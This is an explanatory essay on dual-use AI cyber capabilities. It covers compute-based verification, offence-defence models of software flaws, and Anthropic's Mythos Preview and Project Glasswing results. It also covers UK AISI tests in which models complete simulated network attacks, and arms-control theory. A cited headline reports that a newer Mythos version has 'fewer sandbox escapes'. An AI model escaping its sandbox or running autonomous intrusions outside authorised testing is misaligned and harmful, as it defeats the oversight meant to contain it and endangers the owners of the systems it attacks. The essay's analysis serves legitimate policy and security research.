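# Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Verification of How Much of Them Is Used

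## What is a dual-use AI capability, and how is it consumed?

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI model can do that serves both harmless or defensive ends and harmful or offensive ones. Finding flaws in software is a standard example. Rules for such capabilities are hard to write because a ban also removes their benefits, and a rule about purpose works only if somebody can find out the purpose. One proposal is to check how much AI work an organisation or country does, since all of it runs on physical chips, and each chip can do only a limited amount of work in a day.

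*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on software flaws. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a short instruction to find a security vulnerability, a flaw that an outsider could use to crash the program or take control of it. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated these steps if necessary. It then reported that it had found nothing, or reported a bug along with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration attack, which security researchers call an exploit.

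The program's owner can use that report to repair the flaw, and an intruder can use it to break in. Until the report leaves the machine, the instruction, code, model and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so even a complete recording of the computation would not show who was going to read the result. The demonstration attack doesn't distinguish the cases either, because owners also want one as proof that the flaw is real. The cases differ only later, when the owner writes a patch or the intruder prepares to break in.

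Anthropic had not trained the model specially for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times what an earlier model had caught two releases before. In Anthropic's own tests on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, the new model built working exploits 181 times, while the earlier one succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

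### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a mid-2024 policy brief by the European think tank CFG, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the term to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A model for medical diagnosis could also help with battlefield triage, and computing capacity set aside for climate modelling could run simulations for military planners.

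In computer security, by contrast, "dual-use" usually means that a capability helps both defenders and attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* uses the term this way when it calls the cyber capabilities of advanced models "inherently dual-use". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, likewise says that systems that write working code also help people create malicious code.

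These meanings cut across each other. A criminal gang that breaks into a hospital's network is civilian and on the attack, while an army that patches its own payroll system is military and on the defensive. From here on, "dual-use" refers to harmless or defensive ends on one side and harmful or offensive ends on the other, whoever pursues them; where the civilian and military sense matters, the text says so. (Which side gains more from AI is a separate and disputed matter.)

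Lawmakers have not settled on either meaning of "dual-use" for AI. CFG found no multilateral consensus that advanced AI counts as dual-use. The American executive order then in force called general-purpose models dual-use, partly because they might help people exploit software flaws, but the European Union's AI Act did not use the term for models.

### Chips, operations and tokens

Today's AI models are essentially very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. To run a model, a computer combines its weights with numbers that represent the input, using an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors that do this arithmetic efficiently.

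Compute is the calculation that AI chips do, counted in these operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people also use the word for the hardware, or for its speed in operations per second. The amount of compute and the speed of the hardware are different quantities, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Multiplying a chip's speed by the time it runs gives the amount.

Developers train a model on a very large body of data, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting its weights to reduce them. Running the finished model is called inference. Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and produce their output one token at a time. When a model searches for a software flaw, it uses tokens for every line of code it reads and every step of reasoning it writes out. Recent "reasoning" models write out many such steps, and the *International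 AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the past year's progress to techniques of this sort, which use more compute during inference.

Inference has long used more compute than training, though training gets most of the attention in AI policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites company estimates from around 2020 that inference made up 60 percent of machine-learning energy use at Google and about 90 percent of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business.

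### What a run uses up

Finding one flaw does not make a model less able to find the next. Anyone who holds the file containing the model's weights can copy it at almost no cost. Knowledge is not used up either, so a thousand people can read the same bug report. Sastry and colleagues contrast data, algorithms and trained models, which can be copied freely, with computing hardware, which has finite throughput. While one user's job occupies part of a chip's capacity, no other job can use that part.

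Using an AI capability consumes chip time. The chip remains usable after a job, but the hours spent on that job are gone, and nobody can store idle hours for later.

Searching for flaws takes a lot of chip time because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. Carlini and colleagues ran their model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Anyone who wants such results also has to pay for the runs that fail. Many AI companies already bill for chip time indirectly by charging per token, and Sastry and colleagues describe that price as an attempt to account for the compute behind each token.

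"Capability consumption" means the amount of a given kind of work that an actor obtains by running AI models over a period, such as all the searches for software flaws that a company runs in a month. The phrase is slightly misleading, because running the models uses up compute but leaves the capability intact. The work can also come from someone else's chips. A government that buys or steals a finished bug report gets the result without running a model, and a count of its chips would not show it.

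### Two operations per parameter per token

The compute that a run takes is fairly easy to estimate. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, sets out. The estimate appears already in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Many newer models send each token through only a part of their weights, so the current form of the rule, which *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives, counts only these active parameters:

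$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and let it process 1 million tokens, about the length of several long novels:

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{6} = 2 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

A chip that achieves $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second gets through this in

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{17}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 500 \text{ seconds},$$

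a little over eight minutes. Operators often spread a model of this size over several chips, in which case the 500 chip-seconds divide among them. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token instead of two, because after each pass through the model the chip must also work backwards to calculate how every weight should change, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one.

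The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it. In the formula from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the ratio of this extra work to the main term is the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. With a width of 10,000, a text of 12,000 tokens adds a tenth to the count, and one of 120,000 tokens doubles it. Newer designs can shrink the extra term, but it can't always be ignored when a model reads a large program.

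The gap between the operations a chip could do and those it does is bigger. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, because the chip can process many tokens at once. Generating an answer is slower, because the chip produces one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a model with 7 billion parameters on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second, enough for about 22,000 tokens a second at 14 billion operations per token. But the weights take up 14 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes a second, so a single user gets about 145 tokens a second and more than 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity sits idle.

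Faster arithmetic does not relieve this memory bottleneck. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), even a chip with the fastest external memory can give one user at most a few tens of tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users at once, so that the chip fetches the weights once for all of them, but serving too many causes a noticeable delay. The 500 seconds in the example therefore assume efficient use, and the same $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations may well occupy a chip for several times as long. An observer who knows only that a chip ran for an hour cannot tell how much work it did.

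### Compute, capability and harm

The amount of compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and to the damage somebody might do with that capability. Compute and capability are still related, since developers who used more compute for training have fairly reliably got more capable models.

Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Two older models each reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control over what the program does next, on ten separate targets. The models had the same number of runs but may not have used equal compute, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by the length of the runs alone.

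There are also general reasons to expect unequal results from equal compute. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Sastry and colleagues point out that choosing the best of many attempts by a small model can match fewer attempts by a large one, and that specialised systems sometimes do impressive things with far less compute than the leading general ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add that the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time. If it does, a treaty's fixed limit on operations would restrict that capability less each year.

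The relation between compute and the number of attempts is much tighter for a single model. Twice the compute produces roughly twice the tokens, and so about twice as many attempts of the same length. Comparing different models requires a way to convert between their operations, and the tools for measuring this are weak. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that AI cyber capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them.

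The amount of compute used is an even weaker guide to harm. The $50 run on OpenBSD mattered more than hundreds of others that cost about as much, and whether it led to a repair or an intrusion depended on who held the report. Sastry and colleagues accept that some inferences have far greater impact than others, and that compute is less closely linked to impact in deployment than to capability in training.

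### Declarations and the parties who check them

Any check on how much AI an organisation or country uses starts with a declaration, in which the inspected party, a company or government, states what chips it has and what it has used them for. A verifier, which can be a government body or an independent third party, then checks the declaration. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the inspected party the "Prover", a term from computer security, and say the verifier must establish both that the declared uses are accurate and that no large uses were left out. Remote verification means doing this with sensors, records or mathematical proofs, without inspectors permanently on site.

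Suppose a company declares that its model, with 100 billion active parameters, processed a certain number of tokens last month. The verifier can convert the tokens into operations by the rule above and compare the total with what the company's chips could have done. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months. A thousand chips at the speed in the example do about $10^{24}$ operations in thirty days, enough for about five million jobs of a million tokens each. One dangerous job would not stand out in a total that large, and Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether an advanced model has to run at scale to be dangerous. They also distinguish compliance from success, since a verifier may confirm that a party respected a technical limit that still fails to serve the policy behind it.

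No treaty or technical standard yet defines a unit for how much AI capability is consumed. International agreements to restrict advanced AI through its hardware are still proposals, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold could be set in total operations, operations per second or another index of processing performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the compute for a model's initial training as an explicit proxy, because the field does not understand AI safety well enough to specify dangerous development directly. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that even the methods for measuring training compute were not fully standardised. These are all measures of compute, and negotiators would still have to choose a unit for the work that an actor gets out of it, such as searches for software flaws.

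## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The idea comes from the study of land war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on its own forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

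Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extend the idea to other kinds of attack, including attacks on computers. They tie each balance to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so AI as a whole has no single balance. They also point out a hidden assumption in the 3-to-1 example, namely that if 3 million dollars beats 1 million, then 6 million must beat 2 million. The ratio may in fact change as both sides spend more. Their own measure therefore depends on how much the defender invests, $D$, and compares it with the attacker's investment, $A$:

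$$R(D) = \frac{D}{\text{smallest } A \text{ that gives the attacker a chosen degree of success}}$$

This inverts the older ratio, so a higher $R$ means an easier attack. An AI model that finds software flaws cheaply works like extra investment for anyone who runs it. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on how $R$ changes when both sides' investments grow together.

### More searching on both sides

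Garfinkel and Dafoe expect several kinds of conflict to show what they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of investment, growth on both sides helps the attacker, who finds gaps in the defence, but at high levels it helps the defender, who has closed most of them. For example, half a wall along a border is worth little because the attacker can go round it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

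In software, the gaps are "zero-days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Let $N$ be the number of flaws in a system, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is then

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

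Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws in a program that has 100 of them. If each finds 10, they will mostly have found different ones, and the attacker will hold 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker will hold 25. If each finds 90, the attacker will again hold 9, because the defender will already know about nearly everything the attacker has found. The measure $R$ follows the same curve. To find a single zero-day, an attacker needs 2 units of effort when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, 10 units when the defender has found 90, and 100 units when the defender has found 99.

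The balance then depends on how many flaws the software has. With 10,000 flaws and 100 finds on each side, the attacker holds 99 zero-days, and if both sides double their effort, it holds 196, so the defender's work makes almost no difference. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) regards most modern software as roughly like this, with so many flaws that finding and fixing them all is impractical. On that view, large programs are still far from the point where more searching favours defence, though a small and heavily examined program could reach it much sooner.

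The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that finds rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several of these assumptions and found that the basic pattern held. One relaxation, allowing the two sides' discoveries to be related, matters a good deal for AI because sides that use similar tools may find the same flaws. That helps the defender, since a flaw that both know about is no longer a zero-day. Withers raises the related question of whether stronger models find everything that weaker ones find, which researchers could test. If they do, a defender with the best model has less to fear from an attacker with an older one.

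### The delay before repair

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as closed from the moment the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to confirm the flaw and write a patch, and then users have to install it. A small extension, which is not in their article, shows how much this matters. Let $r$ be the share of the defender's finds for which users have installed the repair. If both sides put in the same effort $x$, up to $N$, the number of flaws the attacker can use is

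$$x \times \frac{N - r x}{N}$$

For the program with 100 flaws this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if users install every repair at once | Usable by the attacker if users have installed half the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

The expression peaks at $x = N/2r$. When $r$ is one half or less, that peak is at or beyond the total number of flaws, so more searching by both sides keeps giving the attacker more flaws to use, however good the defender's tools are at finding them.

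Patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program helps them find the flaw. Withers reports that attackers typically need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack, that this time has been falling, and that AI could cut it further. Defenders could install patches automatically as soon as they appear, but a faulty patch can bring systems down, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

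### Other influences on the balance

Withers judges that AI has so far helped defenders on balance. Attacks often run faster than human staff can react, and networks are too large for staff to watch. Automated tools help with both problems. He also describes three developments that could reverse this balance.

Cost is the factor most directly related to compute. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them everywhere. The strongest AI models need substantial compute for every search. A defender's costs grow with the amount of software it has to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one promising part. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers, but developers still charge tens of dollars per million output tokens for their best models at launch. A defender who wants to use the best model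 on every system therefore doesn't benefit fully from falling prices.

AI could also automate every stage of an attack. Sophisticated attacks can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which Withers says is part of the reason Russian cyberattacks played only a modest role in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Full automation could let a state time such attacks to support a military operation. Unreliable models also hurt attackers less than defenders, because a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a failed defensive tool may shut down the network it protects. Withers says he gives these possibilities more space than the defensive case because they would be destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for them is stronger.

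Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, look beyond computer security and group the influences on the balance under six headings:

- the model's raw capability, meaning how many fields it covers and how well it performs in each
- who can use the model, and how much control they have over its inputs and outputs
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to another model
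- how its developer releases it, and how easily it runs on different hardware and software
- safeguards, including refusals and the monitoring of use
- the political and legal setting, such as tension between states and the strength of regulation

Most of these factors can help both attackers and defenders. If a developer publishes a model's weights, defenders can adapt it to detect a new kind of attack, and attackers can remove its safeguards. Corsi and colleagues suspect that attackers often have the easier task, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They identify access as a possible bottleneck, because tight control limits how far people can use even a very capable model for attack or defence. Their framework has no weights or measurements yet, so it can serve as a checklist but can't determine whether a particular model favours attackers or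 defenders.

### Attack tests on a simulated network

In September 2025, Withers described an AI system that could carry out an entire cyberattack as speculative. Seven months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI model had completed its simulated attack on a corporate network for the first time. The simulation, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

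Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

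The networks were easier targets than many real ones. The attacker started with access to the network, and there were no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks, but says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The tests measured attacks on networks with almost no investment in defense, so they don't show what happens when the defender uses the same model.

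Soon after Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic, sees such skill as a by-product of general progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that sceptics are reassured because OpenAI launched a model of similar ability and no cyber catastrophe followed. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because most state cyber operations are covert and a stolen password or a quiet intrusion may not come to light for months.

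In AISI's simulations the model carried out the cyberattack itself, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work. A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could get advice from mid-2025 AI models, while others had only the internet. The group with AI did not complete the whole series significantly more often. A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and the models are now more than a year old, but the result is a reason not to assume that the cyber findings apply to other dual-use fields.

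### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The fullest public record of AI in defence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Large companies could often act on the results. Mozilla did so with Firefox, and Palo Alto Networks shipped five times its usual number of patches in its latest release, according to The Decoder.

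The outcome was different for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers from independent security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these serious findings and judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws and 62.4 percent to be as serious as the model had estimated.

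A dashboard tracks the flaws Anthropic has disclosed to maintainers and how many have been patched. On 22 May, it listed 1,596 disclosed flaws, and Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it listed 5,087 disclosed flaws and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3.

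The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that serious flaws take about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. That average can only include flaws that have been patched, so it understates the delay for the rest. Users also remain at risk until they install the patch. For example, one of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library now has a patch, but each device stays exposed until it receives the new version.

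These figures come mostly from Anthropic, which sells the model, and outsiders have trouble checking them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic withholds the details that would explain it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer repairs, with only 217 of 37,966 reported findings marked as fixed. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, because it sells information about vulnerabilities. Its count of 217 repairs differs from Anthropic's 629, and the two counts start from different totals, so neither gives a firm repair rate.

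On either count, the repaired share for open-source projects is far below one half. If attackers search the same projects with similar tools, more searching on both sides will for now tend to help the attackers. Mozilla repaired the flaws it found in Firefox, so Firefox looks more like the column of the table in which users install every repair. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and identified only two of them as having been exploited in real attacks. That is encouraging, but the count doesn't cover flaws that attackers found for themselves, which they don't usually disclose.

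### Rules about users

The same bug report can help someone fix a flaw or exploit it, so developers now restrict who can use their strongest tools. Glasswing, one such scheme, started with a small group of partners and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI likewise reserves the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for vetted users. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November version of Mythos is better at finding flaws.

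Giving defenders early access has a clear advantage over general release because it raises the defender's effort without raising the attacker's. In the program with 100 flaws, if the attacker finds 10 and the defender goes from finding 10 to finding 50, the attacker's expected zero-days fall from 9 to 5. The gain depends on defenders finishing their repairs before others catch up. GPT-5.5 was openly available by the time Anthropic published its first Glasswing results, so the head start may last only weeks. Theft could end it sooner, and Withers notes that Anthropic does not consider its own systems secure against a determined effort by the most advanced state attackers.

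Vetting works best inside one country, or among allies, where the parties broadly agree on who counts as a defender and a court can punish an approved user who breaks the rules. Between rivals that agreement is missing. Since 2018, the doctrine of US Cyber Command has been to keep a lasting presence inside adversaries' networks and disrupt threats before anyone launches them. Washington regards this work as defence, and the government whose networks the Americans have entered has every reason to see an attack. A Chinese agency could approve its own operators on the same grounds. Anthropic plans to expand Glasswing with the American government and its allies, so a rival would have good reason to read the list of trusted users as a list of potential attackers. (That mistrust also makes formal limits hard to agree on, for reasons the next section takes up.)

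### What a total can and cannot show

A rival government that does not trust another state's users might still be able to check how much AI work they do. Let $T$ be the compute available to a state in a month and $c$ the compute that one search for flaws takes with a given model. Then

$$\text{searches for attack} + \text{searches for defence} \leq \frac{T}{c}$$

If the right-hand side is 1,000, the state cannot have run 2,000 searches on its own chips that month. But the total would be the same whether it ran 1,000 searches on its own hospitals' software or on another country's power grid. Even a record of what each search examined might not show whether the purpose was defense or attack, because many countries use the same programs. A state that finds a flaw in one of them can protect its own systems and keep the flaw to use against others.

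Lowering the total does not necessarily make defence easier either. Suppose two rivals would each find 90 of the 100 flaws in the program, but a treaty limits them to 50 each. If users install repairs at once, the treaty leaves an attacker with 25 zero-days instead of 9, which helps attackers. If users have installed only half the repairs, it leaves 37.5 usable flaws instead of 49.5, which helps defenders. Negotiators would need to know how many flaws remain and how fast people repair them, and they can't learn either from measuring compute.

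## Why do rivals rarely agree to limit dual-use technology?

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. A government that builds missiles to deter an attack also gains the means to carry one out. Its neighbour can't be sure which purpose the missiles serve, so it builds its own, and both states end up poorer and no safer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) recounts that John Herz coined the term in 1950 and that Robert Jervis later showed that this spiral can happen even when every state prefers peace. AI that finds software flaws fits this pattern well because the same search can be used for defence or attack.

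If two rivals would otherwise buy weapons that cancel each other out, they could agree not to buy them and share the savings. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely do this because the openness that reveals cheating also reveals weaknesses, which the other side can exploit. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but the paper argues that this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it.

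### The minimum and maximum of openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state, the inspected party, could build new arms, and its rival, the verifier, wants to stop it. In each period, the inspected party can try to arm in secret at a cost $k$. The attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and success becomes public at once because the newly armed state wants to use its power in bargaining. If the attempt fails, the verifier detects it with probability $\tau$.

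Under a deal, the verifier makes concessions for as long as it sees no cheating. It can afford them because the deal spares both sides an arms race or a war. Let $S$ be the value of what they save together, and $G$ the inspected party's gain from having the new arms, compared with what it would have after being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount on later periods, the inspected party will comply if

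$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

The left side of the condition is what a rival can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. It loses the concessions if the attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and the verifier notices. For example, with the invented values $S = 10$, $G = 60$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the condition becomes $1 + 9\tau \geq 5$, so the verifier needs at least a 44 percent chance of noticing each failed attempt. If the chance of success rises from 10 to 12 percent and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 57 percent.

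Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough detection by themselves, and then the two sides can sign a deal without inspections. Otherwise the inspected party has to open up. This raises $\tau$, but it may also improve the verifier's prospects in a war, since an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman add up two values: what the verifier could get by attacking after it has looked inside, and what the inspected party could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If the sum is more than the total the two sides have to share, no division of it can keep both in the deal. This sets a maximum level of openness, and a deal that needs inspections can exist only if

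$$\tau_{\min} \leq \tau_{\max}$$

In the example, a maximum of 60 percent would allow a deal anywhere between 44 and 60 percent. With a maximum of 30 percent, no deal would work, although both sides would be better off with the limit than without it.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the inspected party was arming, no matter how quickly that party could arm or how little the two sides trusted each other. The obstacle is the other information inspectors pick up. Better satellites can help by making inspections unnecessary. A neutral inspector can also help by reporting only whether the party complied, if both sides believe it can keep the rest secret.

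Coe and Vaynman test the model on three cases. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators accepted inspections of medium-range missiles only after finding procedures that protected other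 military secrets.

The archives clearly show that officials worried about this trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that deals would have followed without it. Coe and Vaynman argue that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 Iraq War, but Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which would have made any deal fragile. Agreement also depends on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and that each side's wish for the best terms competes with the shared gains. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make an agreement possible.

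Two simplifications in the model matter for AI. First, the verifier can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would change little, while frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest party could be punished. False alarms are a particular risk when permitted and forbidden work look alike. Second, a state can't arm very much in a single period. This assumption fits battleships, which took years to build, better than computers, which can switch to a different program within minutes.

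### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use this trade-off in *Dual Use Deception* to explain why states have limited some dual-use technologies but not others. They use "dual-use" in the older sense of both civilian and military, and describe each technology by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the physical appearance of the military and civilian versions, whether they are produced differently, where and how people deploy them, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a verifier has to look more closely, so the minimum openness needed for verification rises.

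Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when each additional unit is cheap. Inspecting a highly integrated technology also reveals a lot about other things that work similarly or are in the same building. High integration therefore lowers the maximum level of openness.

The two properties give four combinations:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Example | Episodes with an agreement |
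|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 | 2 |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology | 3 |
| High | High | 16 | Warships | 16, of which 3 were terms imposed on defeated powers |
| Low | High | 5 | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 | 1, without verification |

Long-range rockets had few uses, but in the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch satellites and test missiles. Talks on a missile freeze failed after the Soviets rejected inspections. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were on well-known launch pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

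Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States still accepted close inspections, since a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Warships are easier to distinguish from merchant ships because they have heavy guns and armour, but a visit to a shipyard can reveal much about a navy. States therefore agreed to limit warships without inspections and relied on their own intelligence services to check compliance.

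Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration warned in a 1984 report that they could expose sensitive information about other American uses of space. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" and also put cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology in it.

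Vaynman and Volpe tried to include in their data set every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for weapons. No accepted list existed, so they combined earlier studies and checked the result against the text of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. This gave them 24 technologies, five of which changed category over time, for a total of 29 episodes. Judging by the record of negotiations in each episode, they found strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral evidence in five and contradictory evidence in none.

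That record is less impressive than it looks. The same two scholars rated the technologies, the outcomes and how strongly each case supports the theory. The theory also allows for different outcomes in the mixed categories, so both the nuclear agreements and the failed rocket talks count as strong support. The dead zone has only five episodes, and the data set records no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles.

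Technologies that changed category are better evidence, because much else about them stayed the same. Agreements followed when military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart, and stopped when spacecraft became harder to tell apart. But Coe and Vaynman credit the missile agreements of the 1970s to better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focused on physical differences between the rockets. Satellites improved at about the same time as the rockets became easier to tell apart, so the two effects can't be fully separated in this case.

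### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, but it is not one of their 24 technologies. Their rules exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as well as components such as microprocessors. They also treat AI as a single technology, although an agreement could cover chip clusters, model files and military applications. Applying their two properties to each of these separately gives more varied results.

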